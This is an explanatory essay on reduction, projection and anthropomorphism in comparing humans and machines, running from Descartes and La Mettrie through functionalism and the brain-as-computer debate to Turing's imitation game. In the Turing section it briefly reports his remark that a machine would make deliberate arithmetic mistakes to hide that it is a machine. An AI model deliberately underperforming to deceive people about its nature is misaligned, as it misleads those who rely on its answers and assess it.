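# Reduction and Projection in Comparing Humans and Machines

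## What reduction, projection, identity and difference mean

People describe humans in mechanical terms, as when a teacher calls the heart a pump or the brain a computer, and machines in human terms, as when a driver complains that the navigation system is confused. Both habits are older than artificial intelligence (AI). In the seventeenth century René Descartes argued that no machine could arrange words to suit the endless variety of situations in which people speak, and he considered this ability the only reliable outward sign of thought. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges text with a human and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) trace both ideas in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* and add that until recently machines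 conversed too badly for the comparison to become pressing. Large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now converse well enough to make it so.

Philosophers and scientists disagree about how much humans and machines have in common. Some hold that the two are essentially the same kind of thing (an identity model), others that they are essentially different kinds (a difference model), and many take positions in between. People on each side often accuse their opponents of reducing humans to mechanisms or projecting minds into mechanisms. These accusations are hard to assess, partly because "reduce" and "project" have several senses.

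### Reduction

To reduce something is to explain or describe it wholly in terms of something simpler. The verb "reduce" comes from the Latin for "bring back". According to *Scientific Reduction* (van Riel and Van Gulick, 2025), someone who reduces heat to the energy of moving molecules holds that heat can, in some relevant sense, be brought back to that energy. Heat still exists on this view. The summary of reductionism on PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing, contrasts reduction, which works through relations such as identity or composition, with replacement and elimination. For example, a philosopher who holds that pain is activity in the nervous system reduces pain, while one who holds that there is only nervous activity and no pain eliminates it. Listeners often hear "people are nothing but mechanisms" as elimination when the speaker meant reduction.

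The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* (2008) separates three kinds of reduction, and the separation carries over to humans and machines.

Ontological reduction is a thesis about what exists, namely that each particular organism consists of nothing but molecules and their interactions. In its weaker form, every individual biological process is identical with some individual physical or chemical process. In its stronger form, every type of biological process is identical with some type of physical or chemical process. The difference matters for machines. If this morning's headache is one particular event in one particular brain, we can't infer whether a creature with quite different insides could have a headache. But if headaches as a type are one type of event in nerve cells, a creature without nerve cells cannot have one. Most philosophers and biologists now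 accept the weaker form by default, although they still dispute its details.

Methodological reduction is the advice to study a system at the lowest possible level, typically by taking it apart and examining the pieces. It is more controversial, because critics have argued that researchers who work only this way systematically overlook some features of the whole.

Explanatory reduction is the idea that the features of the parts can explain the features of the whole. The Encyclopedia groups it with the stricter idea that one theory can be deduced from another, calls both epistemic reduction, and reports that philosophers of biology have argued most about this kind of reduction.

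None of the three straightforwardly entails another. A bank run consists of people, and people consist of molecules, yet an economist who wants to know why the run began on a Tuesday will ask about rumours and deposits. She can fully accept ontological reduction and still think that a molecular study of the queue would waste money and explain nothing. Someone can take the same position about minds.

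### Projection, anthropomorphism and mechanomorphism

Projection, the opposite of reduction, means ascribing features of a more complex thing to a simpler one. The systems theorist Wolfgang Hofkirchner (2021), in *Digital Humanism*, describes projection as upgrading complexity and reduction as downgrading it. He gives no scale for measuring complexity, so in practice one has to ask about particular features, such as whether a given machine has goals or feels pain.

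Anthropomorphism is the ascription of human characteristics, especially mental ones, to something that is not human. It is the most familiar kind of projection, but not the only one. Freire and colleagues point out that people can treat a river or a mountain as alive without ascribing a human-like psychology to it, which anthropologists call animism. They also divide the mental features that people ascribe into agency, which includes planning and self-control, and experience, which includes pain and pleasure. Someone can credit a chess program with a plan, for example, without crediting it with disappointment at losing.

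Writers disagree about whether anthropomorphism is a mistake by definition. Placani (2024), in *Anthropomorphism in AI*, treats it as a form of hype and a fallacy, in which people attribute human-like traits to AI systems that lack them. Freire and colleagues use the word for the attribution itself, whether or not the system's design or behaviour warrants it. The philosopher Kristin Andrews (2011), in *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, gives a good reason to prefer the neutral use, drawn from research on animals. She notes that scientists in that field define anthropomorphism as ascribing *uniquely* human mental characteristics to animals. Finding out which characteristics are unique should involve looking for them in other species, but she argues that the charge has a "pre-empirical role": critics bring it against a research programme on theoretical grounds before the research is done, and they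 disagree about which characteristics are uniquely human. This is easier to do when the word itself implies a mistake. Karlsson (2012), in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, likewise describes a project in human-animal studies to treat anthropomorphism as a habit of language that people may or may not use fallaciously.

Capraro (2026), in *LLMorphism*, traces "mechanomorphism", the less familiar counterpart of anthropomorphism, to R. H. Waters, who introduced it in 1948 as "a new term for an old mode of thought". Waters meant the interpretation of human behaviour through concepts and processes characteristic of machines. In 1986 L. R. Caporael used the word for ascribing the traits of machines to people, the reverse of anthropomorphism, in which people treat machines as human-like. Some later writers, including Freire and colleagues, extend the term to anything that is not a machine,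 such as animals. Hofkirchner calls the human case "technomorphism".

Mechanomorphism need not be reductive. William Harvey, the seventeenth-century physician, likened the heart to a pump and its motion to interlocking gears. Yet he remained an Aristotelian who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, constantly kept in view how the parts related to the whole organism. Descartes objected and sought to explain the heartbeat by matter in motion alone, without appeal to what the heart is for. He held that blood heats up in the heart and expands, much as a fermenting liquid does. His approach was reductive because he tried to explain the organ wholly in mechanical terms, whereas Harvey used a feature of machines to describe it.

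### Three claims in one sentence

"Humans are machines" can express at least three different claims, and they need different evidence.

The claim that humans are machines can mean that the two are the same kind of thing. Whether that is true depends on what counts as a machine. Hofkirchner means a mechanism that people have prepared to serve a goal and to behave as predictably as possible, and a human being is clearly not one of those. If a machine is any system whose behaviour follows from its parts and their arrangement, many scientists would say that a human being is one, and so are a tree and a thunderstorm. Two people can therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether humans are machines, because they define the word differently.

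Comparing humans to machines can also mean claiming only that they share some property. This claim is much weaker than a claim of identity, and it is often plainly true. Whales and submarines both dive, for example, but they are different kinds of thing. Capraro warns against picturing human thought as the workings of an LLM, yet he accepts that humans also predict, generalise from experience, imitate and recombine learned patterns. He objects when people inflate these partial similarities into a general account of human cognition.

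It can also mean that a machine is a useful model of a human for some purpose. A transport planner may forecast traffic quite well by treating commuters as devices that minimise travel time. We judge such a model by how well it serves its purpose, and its success doesn't show what commuters are like when they are not commuting.

Karlsson shows how easily an author can slide from saying that animals are like machines in a specific sense to saying that they are machines. His example is John S. Kennedy, a critic of anthropomorphism in the study of animal behaviour, who compared an animal to a heat-seeking missile. Engineers built the missile for a purpose and it moves accordingly, but the missile itself has no purpose. Kennedy argued that evolution has likewise given animals behaviour that looks purposeful without the animals themselves being purposeful. Karlsson finds the comparison helpful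 for separating why a behaviour exists from how it works. But he objects that Kennedy goes on to use it as evidence that animals have no conscious purposes, because missiles have none. Karlsson also offers a more generous reading, on which Kennedy only recommends describing animals *as if* they were mindless until there is evidence to the contrary. That would be a methodological reduction, and it would not settle anything about animal minds.

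### Levels of description

Whether two things are the same also depends on the level of description. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr set out three levels for describing any system that processes information. The computational level covers what task the system performs and why that task is appropriate. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the procedure it uses to get from one to the other. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

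When a pocket calculator adds 27 and 15, its task is addition, which a shopkeeper needs to total a bill. Its procedure may well look odd to a person. Many calculators store each decimal digit as a separate group of four binary digits, so seven is 0111 and five is 0101. Adding these gives 1100, or twelve, which is too large for one decimal digit. The calculator therefore adds six, which leaves 0010 (two) in the units place and carries one to the tens, where two, one and the carried one make four. Its physical parts are transistors that switch between voltages.

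A child who does the sum on paper performs the same task. Her procedure is similar but not identical. She remembers that seven and five make twelve, writes down the two and carries the one. Her brain, hand and pencil have almost nothing physically in common with the calculator's parts. So "the child and the calculator do the same thing" is true of the task, roughly true of the procedure and false of the parts. It is correct that the calculator is "only switching transistors", but this has no bearing on whether it adds. Being able to add also does not show that it knows what a number is.

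An LLM can be described in the same way once it is clear how it works. It produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. The program splits the text so far, including the user's message, into tokens and converts each into a long list of numbers. A neural network, which is a very large set of simple arithmetical units arranged in layers, combines these lists layer by layer, so that the numbers for each token come to depend on the tokens before it. The network then assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the following token. The probabilities depend on the network's weights, typically billions of numbers set during training. Software runs the network on huge amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probability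 of the token that actually came next. Developers usually then train the network further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, by strengthening the kinds of answer that people or automatic checks rate as good.

"It just predicts the next word" is therefore a description at Marr's computational level, and a partial one, since later training aims at good answers and not only at likely ones. It doesn't specify how the trained network computes its probabilities, just as "it adds" doesn't specify how a calculator carries digits. "It just multiplies numbers" describes the arithmetic but not what the arithmetic achieves.

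### Hofkirchner's classification

In his 2021 chapter, Hofkirchner sorts the ways of relating humans and machines into three classes. Each class comes with a style of research, a view of what humans and machines are, and a policy for designing technology. The table gives each class's view of what humans and machines are.

| Class | Type of view | What its holders assert | Varieties |
|---|---|---|---|
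| Conflation | Monist | Humans and machines are essentially the same | Anthropomorphism (machines resemble humans); technomorphism (humans resemble machines) |
| Disconnection | Dualist | Humans and machines belong to separate classes of thing | Anthropocentrism (the human is unique); technocentrism (the machine is unique); interactivism (separate things interact on an equal footing) |
| Combination | Dialectical | Humans and machines share some features and differ in others | Techno-social systemism, Hofkirchner's own view |

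He uses "dialectical" to mean that the two sides belong together without being equal, since machines are products of humans. Interactivism starts from the interaction of humans and machines rather than from the nature of either. His main example is the sociologist Bruno Latour's actor-network theory, in which people and devices both count as "actants".

Suppose a kettle arrives cracked. The buyer writes to the shop's chatbot, which replies with an apology and orders a refund. The buyer then tells a friend, "The chatbot understood my complaint."

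Both kinds of monist can accept the sentence, but for opposite reasons. An anthropomorphist credits the chatbot with the understanding of a sympathetic clerk, and thinks it grasped what had gone wrong and why it was annoying. A technomorphist thinks a clerk's understanding was never more than converting certain words into a suitable response, which the chatbot also did.

A dualist who puts humans at the centre rejects the sentence, because in this view only people understand and the chatbot did something else. A technocentrist may also reject it, but without regret, because the machine handled the complaint faster than a clerk, without a clerk's lapses, and didn't need to understand it as a human would. An interactivist starts with how the buyer and chatbot settled the matter between them, rather than with what happened inside either of them.

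On a combined view, "understood" fits what the clerk and the chatbot have in common but misleads about how they differ. Both can classify a message as a report of damage and match it to the right remedy. But the clerk has also handled kettles, may feel embarrassed on the shop's behalf and has to answer to a manager for the refund. Hofkirchner would add that the chatbot is a tool through which the people at the shop act.

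The combined answer looks the most sensible, partly because of how Hofkirchner defines the options. He defines conflation as "the false assertion of identity of what is different" and disconnection as "the false assertion of a difference of what is identical", while combination is finding out what is identical and what is different. So anyone who calls the technomorphist's view of the clerk a conflation is calling it false without giving a reason. The technomorphist will reply that the view overlooks no difference and is therefore not a conflation. Combination itself cannot be false, because it is an inquiry and not a thesis, although its particular findings can be wrong.

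He defines anthropomorphism, in a way that raises a related problem, as asserting a human property in a realm where it is "not an essential property". But things can have properties that are not essential to them. Being left-handed is not essential to human beings, yet some people are left-handed. Likewise, if a machine understood complaints, it would be true to say so even if understanding were not essential to machines. The definition shows that anthropomorphism is a mistake only if "not essential" means "absent", and whether machines lack understanding is the point in dispute.

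Hofkirchner's earlier paper, *Blurring of the Human and the Artificial* (2020), avoids much of this circularity. It draws the same division by asking whether a view gives humans and mechanisms the same degree of complexity, treats each as complex in its own way, or asserts both identity and difference. Those definitions don't use the word "false", so a reader can classify a view before judging it. It is better to use "monist", "dualist" and "combined" as names for positions, and to reserve "conflation" and "disconnection" for positions shown to be mistaken. Hofkirchner's whole argument need not be circular just because the labels are, since he also supports his verdict independently with a list of physical, biological and social differences between humans and machines. If those differences are real and matter as much as he thinks, monism is false and "conflation" is a fair name for it.

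The boundaries between the classes are also loose. Transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings by technological means, appears under both technomorphism, as the wish to engineer people like machines, and technocentrism, as a love of technology. Interactivism is classed as a disconnection, yet Hofkirchner says that treating humans and machines on an equal footing falls back into conflation. Few monists assert identity without any difference. Someone who thinks that the brain is a computer knows that it is not made of silicon. Nearly everyone in the debate agrees that humans and machines share some features and differ in others, but they disagree about which features those are and which matter for having a mind.

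### When a reduction or a projection is a fallacy

A reduction or a projection is a fallacy only if the inference behind it fails. Calling an argument one or the other describes its direction but doesn't establish whether the inference holds.

A reduction fails if the simpler description leaves out something on which the conclusion depends. The reduction of heat to molecular energy leaves out nothing of that kind. "The calculator is only transistors, so it doesn't really add" fails because transistors arranged in that way are how the calculator adds. A projection is weak if the evidence for a feature is poor evidence in that sort of case. "The chatbot apologised, so it felt sorry" is a weak inference because a network trained on text by apologetic people would tend to produce apologies whether or not it felt sorry. "It refunded the kettle and not the toaster in the same order, so it registered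 which item had broken" is much stronger, although one would still want to rule out luck and a person secretly handling the requests.

Both inferences are projections, and both start from the same machine's behaviour. A general ruling for or against anthropomorphism is therefore of little use, and each capacity attributed to a machine needs its own evidence.

A failed inference does not establish the opposite conclusion. Psychologists commonly assume that an animal lacks a mental ability until experiments show otherwise. Andrews points out that if the experiments fall short, this rule justifies only agnosticism, and researchers are wrong to conclude that the ability is absent. The primatologist Frans de Waal called this mistake "anthropodenial". Andrews cites the philosopher Elliott Sober, who holds that one should neither ascribe an ability nor deny it until some observation favors one view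 over the other. She agrees with his analysis but thinks that, in animal research, anthropodenial is a worse error than wrongly ascribing an ability, because it hinders scientific progress.

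## The view that humans are mechanisms

The modern case for regarding humans as mechanisms also began with animals. In the seventeenth century Descartes explained animals and the human body as machines, but he exempted the human mind. A century later the French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie included the mind as well. Neither man could say how a machine might think. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts offered part of an answer in 1943, when they described how nerve cells could carry out logic. In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed that a state counts as mental because of its causal role, not its material.

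### Descartes and La Mettrie

In *A Discourse on Method* (1637), Descartes tried to explain how living bodies move. Earlier thinkers had often credited animals with a lower kind of soul to explain what they share with people, such as feeding, sensing and moving. Descartes proposed that the arrangement of a body's parts is enough to produce its movements. He thought that "animal spirits", something like a very fine wind, rise from the heart to the brain and pass through the nerves into the muscles. As evidence he cited severed heads that keep moving and biting the earth, and the automata of his day, which performed various movements with far fewer parts than an animal. He concluded that nobody could tell a machine with the organs and shape of an ape from a real ape. He made an exception for humans, partly because of his argument about language, and held that God had created their souls separately.

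La Mettrie, in *Man a Machine* (1747), added the premise that the state of the mind always varies with the state of the body. He wanted to explain why physical changes so reliably alter thought and character, which is puzzling if something non-physical does the thinking. Opium can put people to sleep against their will, illness can rob a genius of his wits, and a soldier who has lost an arm may still feel it moving. La Mettrie describes a Swiss bailiff who was a fair and even lenient judge when he fasted, but who could send innocent people to the gallows after a large dinner. Some of his other evidence is worthless, such as his claim that the English are savage partly because they eat their meat bloody. But the general pattern is real, and strokes, anaesthetics and dementia provide much better examples.

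La Mettrie also attacked the exception Descartes had made for language. He suggested sending an ape to Johann Conrad Amman, who had taught deaf pupils to speak, and thought it might learn a language with enough training. Later attempts to teach apes to speak failed almost completely, and researchers still dispute how much language the apes that learned signs acquired. La Mettrie was more accurate about machines. Jacques de Vaucanson had built a mechanical flute player and duck, and La Mettrie thought people should no longer consider a talking mechanical man impossible.

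According to a reference article from EBSCO, La Mettrie objected in 1745 to Descartes' calling animals machines, because Descartes thereby denied that they think and feel. A few years later La Mettrie changed his terminology but not his doctrine, and called both animals and humans machines that feel. In *Man a Machine* he treats thought as a property of organised matter, like electricity. He admitted that he didn't know how matter comes to have this property, and he was content not to know.

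This evidence shows that the mind depends on the body, but not that it is part of the body. A pianist plays badly on a broken piano, even though the two are separate things. La Mettrie answered that mind and body affect each other, since his blood boiled when he lay quietly in bed planning a book, and he asked why anyone should count as two what is plainly one. His answer appeals to simplicity, but a dualist who thinks that soul and body act on each other can explain the same facts.

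### The causal argument for physicalism

Physicalism is the view that everything that exists, minds included, is physical. Its defenders now rely less on correlations like La Mettrie's than on an argument about causes. Suppose a woman decides to stand up, and she stands. The argument has three premises:

1. Mental events have physical effects. Her decision makes her legs straighten.
2. Every physical effect that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Her legs straighten because muscles contract, the muscles contract because of signals from nerves, and so on back into the brain, with no gap for something non-physical to fill.
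3. Physical effects don't routinely have two separate sufficient causes, as a broken window does when two stones hit it at the same instant.

It follows that her decision is one of the physical causes, presumably some activity in her brain. Anyone who holds that the decision is non-physical has to reject one of the premises. Rejecting the first means that the decision accompanies the action but doesn't cause it. This is hard to believe, since it would also mean that pain has never caused anyone to complain of a toothache. Rejecting the third means that nearly every human action has two complete causes that happen to agree, and it is unclear why they should.

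The second premise is the most disputed. Physiologists have traced many nerve signals and have not found any that need a non-physical cause. But nobody has traced a whole decision cell by cell, so the premise is an extrapolation, though a well-supported one. A dualist can reject it, but must then predict that some brain cells fire in ways that physical conditions don't account for. Physicalists also have to adjust the premise if some physical events happen by chance. They can then say that physical causes fix the probability of each event, and that minds don't change that probability from outside the physical world.

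Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that a decision is physical. Clouds are physical too, but they don't decide anything, so a mechanist still has to explain how something physical could reason.

### Nerve cells and logic

*A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943) starts from the premise that a nerve cell either fires or doesn't. A statement is likewise either true or false, so a cell's firing can stand for a statement's truth, and logic can describe how the firing of some cells depends on the firing of others.

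McCulloch and Pitts studied networks of idealised cells. Each cell fires whenever the number of active cells exciting it reaches a threshold, unless another cell blocks it. If two cells excite it and its threshold is two, it fires only when both are active, which corresponds to "and". If its threshold is one, it corresponds to "or". If one cell fires when it is raining and another fires when you are holding an umbrella, then a third cell, excited by the first and blocked by the second, fires only when it is raining and you are not holding an umbrella. McCulloch and Pitts found that for any logical expression that meets certain conditions, there is a network that behaves as the expression describes. They needed more complicated logic for networks with loops, where a signal can keep going round and so retain the fact that something happened earlier.

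McCulloch and Pitts's result helped to explain how a collection of cells could reach a conclusion without a small reasoner inside it. But their cells were idealised. The voltage across a real nerve cell's membrane varies continuously, and physiologists usually describe it with equations rather than logical steps. McCulloch and Pitts therefore showed that networks of simple cells could carry out logic, but not that people think this way.

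They also found that many different assumptions about how the cells work are equivalent. For every network that behaves a certain way under one assumption, another network gives the same results under another, although perhaps not in the same time. So one can know what a network computes without knowing how its cells work.

### Functionalism and the computational theory of mind

In the 1950s several philosophers, including J. J. C. Smart, proposed that types of mental state are identical with types of brain state, much as lightning is a type of electrical discharge. In the 1960s Putnam proposed an alternative, which became known as functionalism, that defines a mental state by its causal role, meaning its causes, its effects and its interactions with other mental states. He wanted to explain how creatures with very different insides could be in the same mental state.

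A car park barrier shows what it means to define a state by its role. Parking costs £2, and the machine takes £1 and £2 coins.

| Current state | Driver inserts £1 | Driver inserts £2 |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Keep barrier down; switch to half-paid | Raise barrier; stay in waiting |
| Half-paid | Raise barrier; switch to waiting | Raise barrier and return £1; switch to waiting |

A machine is "half-paid" if it reacts to coins in the way the table specifies for that state, whatever its parts. In an old machine the state might be the position of a lever, and in a new one an electrical charge. The barrier also shows why functionalists don't define mental states by outward behaviour alone, since a waiting machine and a half-paid one look the same until the next coin goes in. On this view, pain is a much more complicated state of the same general kind. Injury typically causes it, and it typically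 causes wincing, worry and a wish for it to stop.

The computational theory of mind is the more specific claim that the processes filling these roles are computations over representations. A representation stands for something else, as the numeral 7 stands for a number. The theory's supporters want to explain how a physical process can be rational. A calculator's circuits respond to voltages, not numbers, but its designers arranged them so that the changes in voltage match the rules of addition. If the brain has states that stand for things and physical processes that transform them in suitable ways, a person who infers from wet streets that it has rained could be going through a physical process and drawing a sensible conclusion at the same time. One can accept functionalism without the computational theory, because a process that isn't a computation might fill a causal role. Putnam himself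 later abandoned functionalism.

### Multiple realisability

A state is multiply realisable if different kinds of physical thing can fill its role. Computers are the clearest example. Maley (2022) notes in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer* that people have built them from gears, flowing fluid, marbles and Tinkertoys, and that these are computers as literally as silicon ones are. Putnam thought that pain is multiply realisable too, and that an octopus might feel it despite its nervous system being very unlike ours.

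Functionalism supports the claim that humans are mechanisms of some sort. If having a mind depends on how a thing's states are organised, a suitably organised nervous system is enough, and brains need no special ingredient that other physical systems lack. Functionalism doesn't show this by itself, because an immaterial soul whose states stood in the right causal relations would also satisfy the definition. But the causal argument gives a reason to think that in humans those states are physical. Together the two make a stronger case than La Mettrie had.

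Multiple realisability undermines the stronger form of ontological reduction, on which each type of mental state is one type of brain state. An octopus that felt pain without our type of nerve cells would be a counterexample. The weaker form, on which each particular pain is a particular physical event, could still be true.

Defenders of type identity sometimes answer by narrowing their claim. Temperature in a gas is the average energy of its moving molecules, even though a vacuum can have a temperature in a different sense. Pain in humans could likewise be one type of brain state and pain in octopuses another. But human brains also vary. Some children who lose the left hemisphere, which handles language in most people, learn to speak using the right. Others argue that Putnam used a looser standard for comparing pains than for comparing brains. Anyone who counts a human's stabbing toothache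 and an octopus's reaction to an injured arm as the same state should, they say, compare brain states just as loosely. This objection is fair, and it makes the extent of multiple realisability partly an empirical question.

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim turned the causal argument against functionalists. If a brain state is enough to make someone wince, and pain is not identical with that type of brain state, pain seems to have no causal role left. Stephen Yablo replied with the example of a pigeon trained to peck at red things. When the pigeon pecks at a scarlet card, the card's scarlet color is enough to explain the peck. But its redness is still causally relevant, because the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson card too. In the same way, someone might have winced even if a slightly different brain state had filled the role of pain. The reply is plausible, but it works only because red and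 scarlet aren't separate causes. A functionalist who uses it has to treat pain as similarly bound up with the brain state, and a mechanist can readily accept that.

### Is the brain literally a computer?

People who accept the computational theory of mind often say that the brain is a computer. Whether this is a metaphor or a literal claim depends largely on what they mean by "computer".

Baria and Cross (2021), in *The brain is a computer is a brain*, call the comparison between brains and computers a metaphor and criticise its social effects. They say they are not arguing about whether the brain is a computer, and they allow that it may literally be one under an abstract mathematical definition. They compare this to calling a gun a hole-puncher, which is accurate if a hole-puncher is anything that puts holes in things, but would still be a bad slogan for a public campaign. Most people don't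 have the mathematical definition in mind, and Baria and Cross think that comparing brains to computers leads people to credit the human mind with too little complexity and the computer with too much wisdom.

Richards and Lillicrap (2022), the usual opponents in this debate, define a computer as "some physical machinery that can in theory compute any computable function" (quoted in Brette 2022, *Brains as Computers*). A function is computable if mechanically following a finite recipe would give its values. The brain seems to meet this definition, because a person with pencil, paper and unlimited time could follow any such recipe. The brain clearly isn't a computer if the word means a manufactured device that carries out instructions one after another. Richards and Lillicrap therefore consider the debate semantic. Baria and Cross could accept all of this and still object to the slogan, so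 the two papers conflict much less than their conclusions suggest.

Brette disagrees with Richards and Lillicrap more directly. He argues that a computer is a programmable thing, and that the words "can in theory" obscure this. Someone could in theory assemble a large enough pile of electronic components into a circuit for any computable function, but the pile is not a computer. It would become one only with machinery that built the right circuit from a user's instructions. Likewise, an outsider might in theory rewire a cat's brain so that the cat could play chess, but the cat can't do this to itself. Brette thinks that talk of evolution "programming" the brain, or of the brain programming itself, is metaphorical. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield believed that the brain is literally a programmable computer, but he was a dualist who thought that the mind programs it.

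Maley offers a third definition, in which a computer is a mechanism that manipulates physical representations and is sensitive only to the properties that do the representing. A digital circuit can represent 86 by its binary digits, 1010110, with five volts for each 1 and zero volts for each 0. An analog circuit can represent it with a single element at 86 volts. Changing the voltages according to a rule for addition is a computation in either circuit, but painting the circuits red is not, because their color doesn't represent the number.

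Maley applies this to the noctuid moth, which must escape bats. The moth's ear produces nerve signals whose frequency rises with the loudness of a bat's call. The moth steers away from the sound when the frequency is low, and closes its wings or flies erratically when it is high. The frequency represents how loud the call is, and other nerve cells use it to control the wings. Maley concludes that this is literally computation, and probably analog rather than digital. He doesn't claim that everything a brain does is computational, since nerve cells, like other cells, also do a great deal just to stay alive.

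The choice of definition settles a good deal, but under Maley's it is still an empirical question whether a given part of the brain contains representations and manipulates them in the right way. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a representation, so some of the disagreement is still semantic. Still, Maley's definition is more relevant to the computational theory of mind than the one in terms of computable functions. A woman who works through a long division on paper shows that she can follow a recipe, but not that she unconsciously follows recipes when she recognises her sister or loses her temper. Brette similarly says that the scientific question is whether all cognition is a sort of unconscious calculation.

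Humans could still be mechanisms even if the brain turned out not to be a computer. Brette cites the centrifugal governor, which James Watt used to regulate steam engines, as a control system that doesn't run an algorithm. As the engine speeds up, the governor's weights swing outwards and close a valve, which slows the engine down. The governor is obviously a mechanism, so doubting that the brain is a computer isn't by itself a reason to doubt that it is a mechanism.

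### Hofkirchner's four steps down

Hofkirchner objects that technomorphists reduce humans to machines in four steps. They reduce the essential features of society to those of the individual, which he calls an individualistic fallacy. They then reduce the individual to the human body (biologism), the body to its physical substrate (physicalism) and the substrate to mechanisms (mechanicism). He uses "mechanical" to mean strictly deterministic. He also uses "physicalism" for a mistake, whereas philosophers use it for the view that everything is physical, which may be true.

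Suppose Marta lends Tom £500 to repair his van. Tom then loses his job, and she tells him he doesn't have to pay her back.

To forgive the debt, Marta has to release Tom from it, and she can do that only where people recognise debts and a lender's power to cancel them. Someone who looked only at Marta could say that she has stopped expecting the money, but she may just have given up hope, in which case Tom still owes it. A physicalist can accept this without locating the debt in Marta's head. She would say that the debt consists in the way many people, including Tom, the courts and perhaps Marta's heirs, are disposed to act, and that all of these people are physical.

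One could next describe Marta only as a living body. Her pulse slows, her shoulders relax and her throat produces a sentence. This leaves out that she acted from pity and that the debt she forgave was Tom's. Her pulse might have slowed as much after a glass of wine. The physicalist will reply that this description also leaves out most of what the brain does. According to a functionalist, Marta's pity is a state that the news of Tom's bad luck produced and that led her to speak, and something in her nervous system fills that role. It is harder to say what makes this state *about* Tom and his £500. The physicalist will probably appeal to its causal history, which leads back to the loan, but philosophers disagree about whether that is enough.

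A physical description of the same scene would include charges moving along nerves and air vibrating between two people. It would not distinguish a body that is working properly from one that isn't, since a spasm in the throat obeys the same physical laws as speech. It would also miss what different acts of forgiving have in common. Marta could have released Tom by letter, with a nod or by tearing up his IOU, and these have almost nothing in common physically. This is another example of multiple realisability. A physicalist can admit that physics has no word for forgiveness. Like an economist studying a bank run, she can accept that everything involved consists of molecules and still explain it in other terms.

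The last reduction is to strict determinism, the view that the state of the world before the conversation allowed only one outcome. This leaves out chance, and Hofkirchner insists that the physical world does not consist only of mechanisms in his sense. The physicalist can reject this reduction, because on the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics many physical events have only probabilities, and the causal argument can allow for that. The physicalist may add that chance would not help Marta much, since the decision would hardly have been more her own if a random event in her brain had made the difference.

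Hofkirchner is right to object if someone offers one of the lower descriptions as a complete account of what Marta did. But physicalists don't have to do that, because they can hold that the whole arrangement of people, bodies, promises and past events is physical without reducing it to any one of its parts.

A physicalist who wants to distinguish forgiving someone from excusing him still has to explain how a mechanism can be answerable for a promise. La Mettrie expected a materialist to pity the wicked without hating them, because he would regard them as badly made. If Tom had gambled the £500 away, someone with this attitude might excuse him as one excuses a faulty clock. To forgive him, Marta would have to think that he really owed her the money and that she had been right to expect it back.

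## The view that machines can have minds

One can argue that humans and machines are the same kind of thing without describing humans mechanically. The argument can start from what people ordinarily say about one another, for example that a colleague thinks, wants a pay rise or believes the train is late, and hold that the grounds for saying so would apply equally well to some machines. Functionalism allows that machines could have minds, but it gives no simple way of recognising one that does. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a way of recognising thought, and in 1981 the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed one for belief.

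### Turing's imitation game

Turing (1950) began *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* by noting that if the meaning of "think" depends on how people commonly use the word, an opinion poll could settle whether machines think. He considered that absurd and proposed a game as a substitute for the question. In the first version, which has no machine, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Later in the paper the other player is also a man, so the machine has to pass as a human rather than as a woman.

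Typed messages hide the players' bodies, which Turing thought were as irrelevant to thinking as losing a race against an aeroplane. But the interrogator can still ask about almost anything. In Turing's sample exchange, he requests a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, sets a chess problem and asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. After about 30 seconds the witness answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but he later remarks that a machine would deliberately make arithmetic mistakes, because perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

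Turing accepted that a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it would lose the imitation game, which means losing would prove little. He called this objection "a very strong one" but replied that it need not trouble anyone if some machine did play well. Freire and colleagues point out that he also didn't claim that passing would logically guarantee thought.

Turing's main argument for accepting the game is his reply to the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. Jefferson had said in a 1949 lecture that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing answered that if behavior can never be enough evidence, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. By the same standard, the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person, so everyone would have to doubt everyone else. Turing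 wrote that people avoid arguing about this by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

Turing added that teachers already use something like his game in oral examinations, to find out whether a student understands a subject or has only memorised the answers. He imagined examining a machine that had written "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. It says that "a winter's day" would scan, but nobody would like the comparison. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind, and the machine explains that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss such a machine as an easy contrivance.

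This is a good reply to anyone who demands certainty about machines but not about people. However, Jefferson could reject solipsism and still ask for more evidence than conversation. A woman who hears her neighbour groan over a tax form knows that he was born and grew up as she did, that he has a similar brain, and that her own groans come with a certain feeling. She has no comparable knowledge about a machine. People credited one another with thought long before they knew what brains did, as Turing could have pointed out, but they did know that other people had bodies like theirs. Behaviour is therefore real evidence of thought, but it has never been the only evidence, and similar behaviour does not settle whether the inner workings are similar.

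Turing suspected that many other doubts about machines rested on a poor sample. Someone who has seen thousands of machines, each ugly and built for one narrow purpose, concludes that all machines must be like that, much as English children may decide that everybody speaks English. Turing was less convincing about originality. Ada Lovelace had written in the nineteenth century that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could only do what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, but he admitted that this was largely because of his own hasty calculations. He argued more convincingly that people can't be certain their own original work didn't grow out of what they had been taught.

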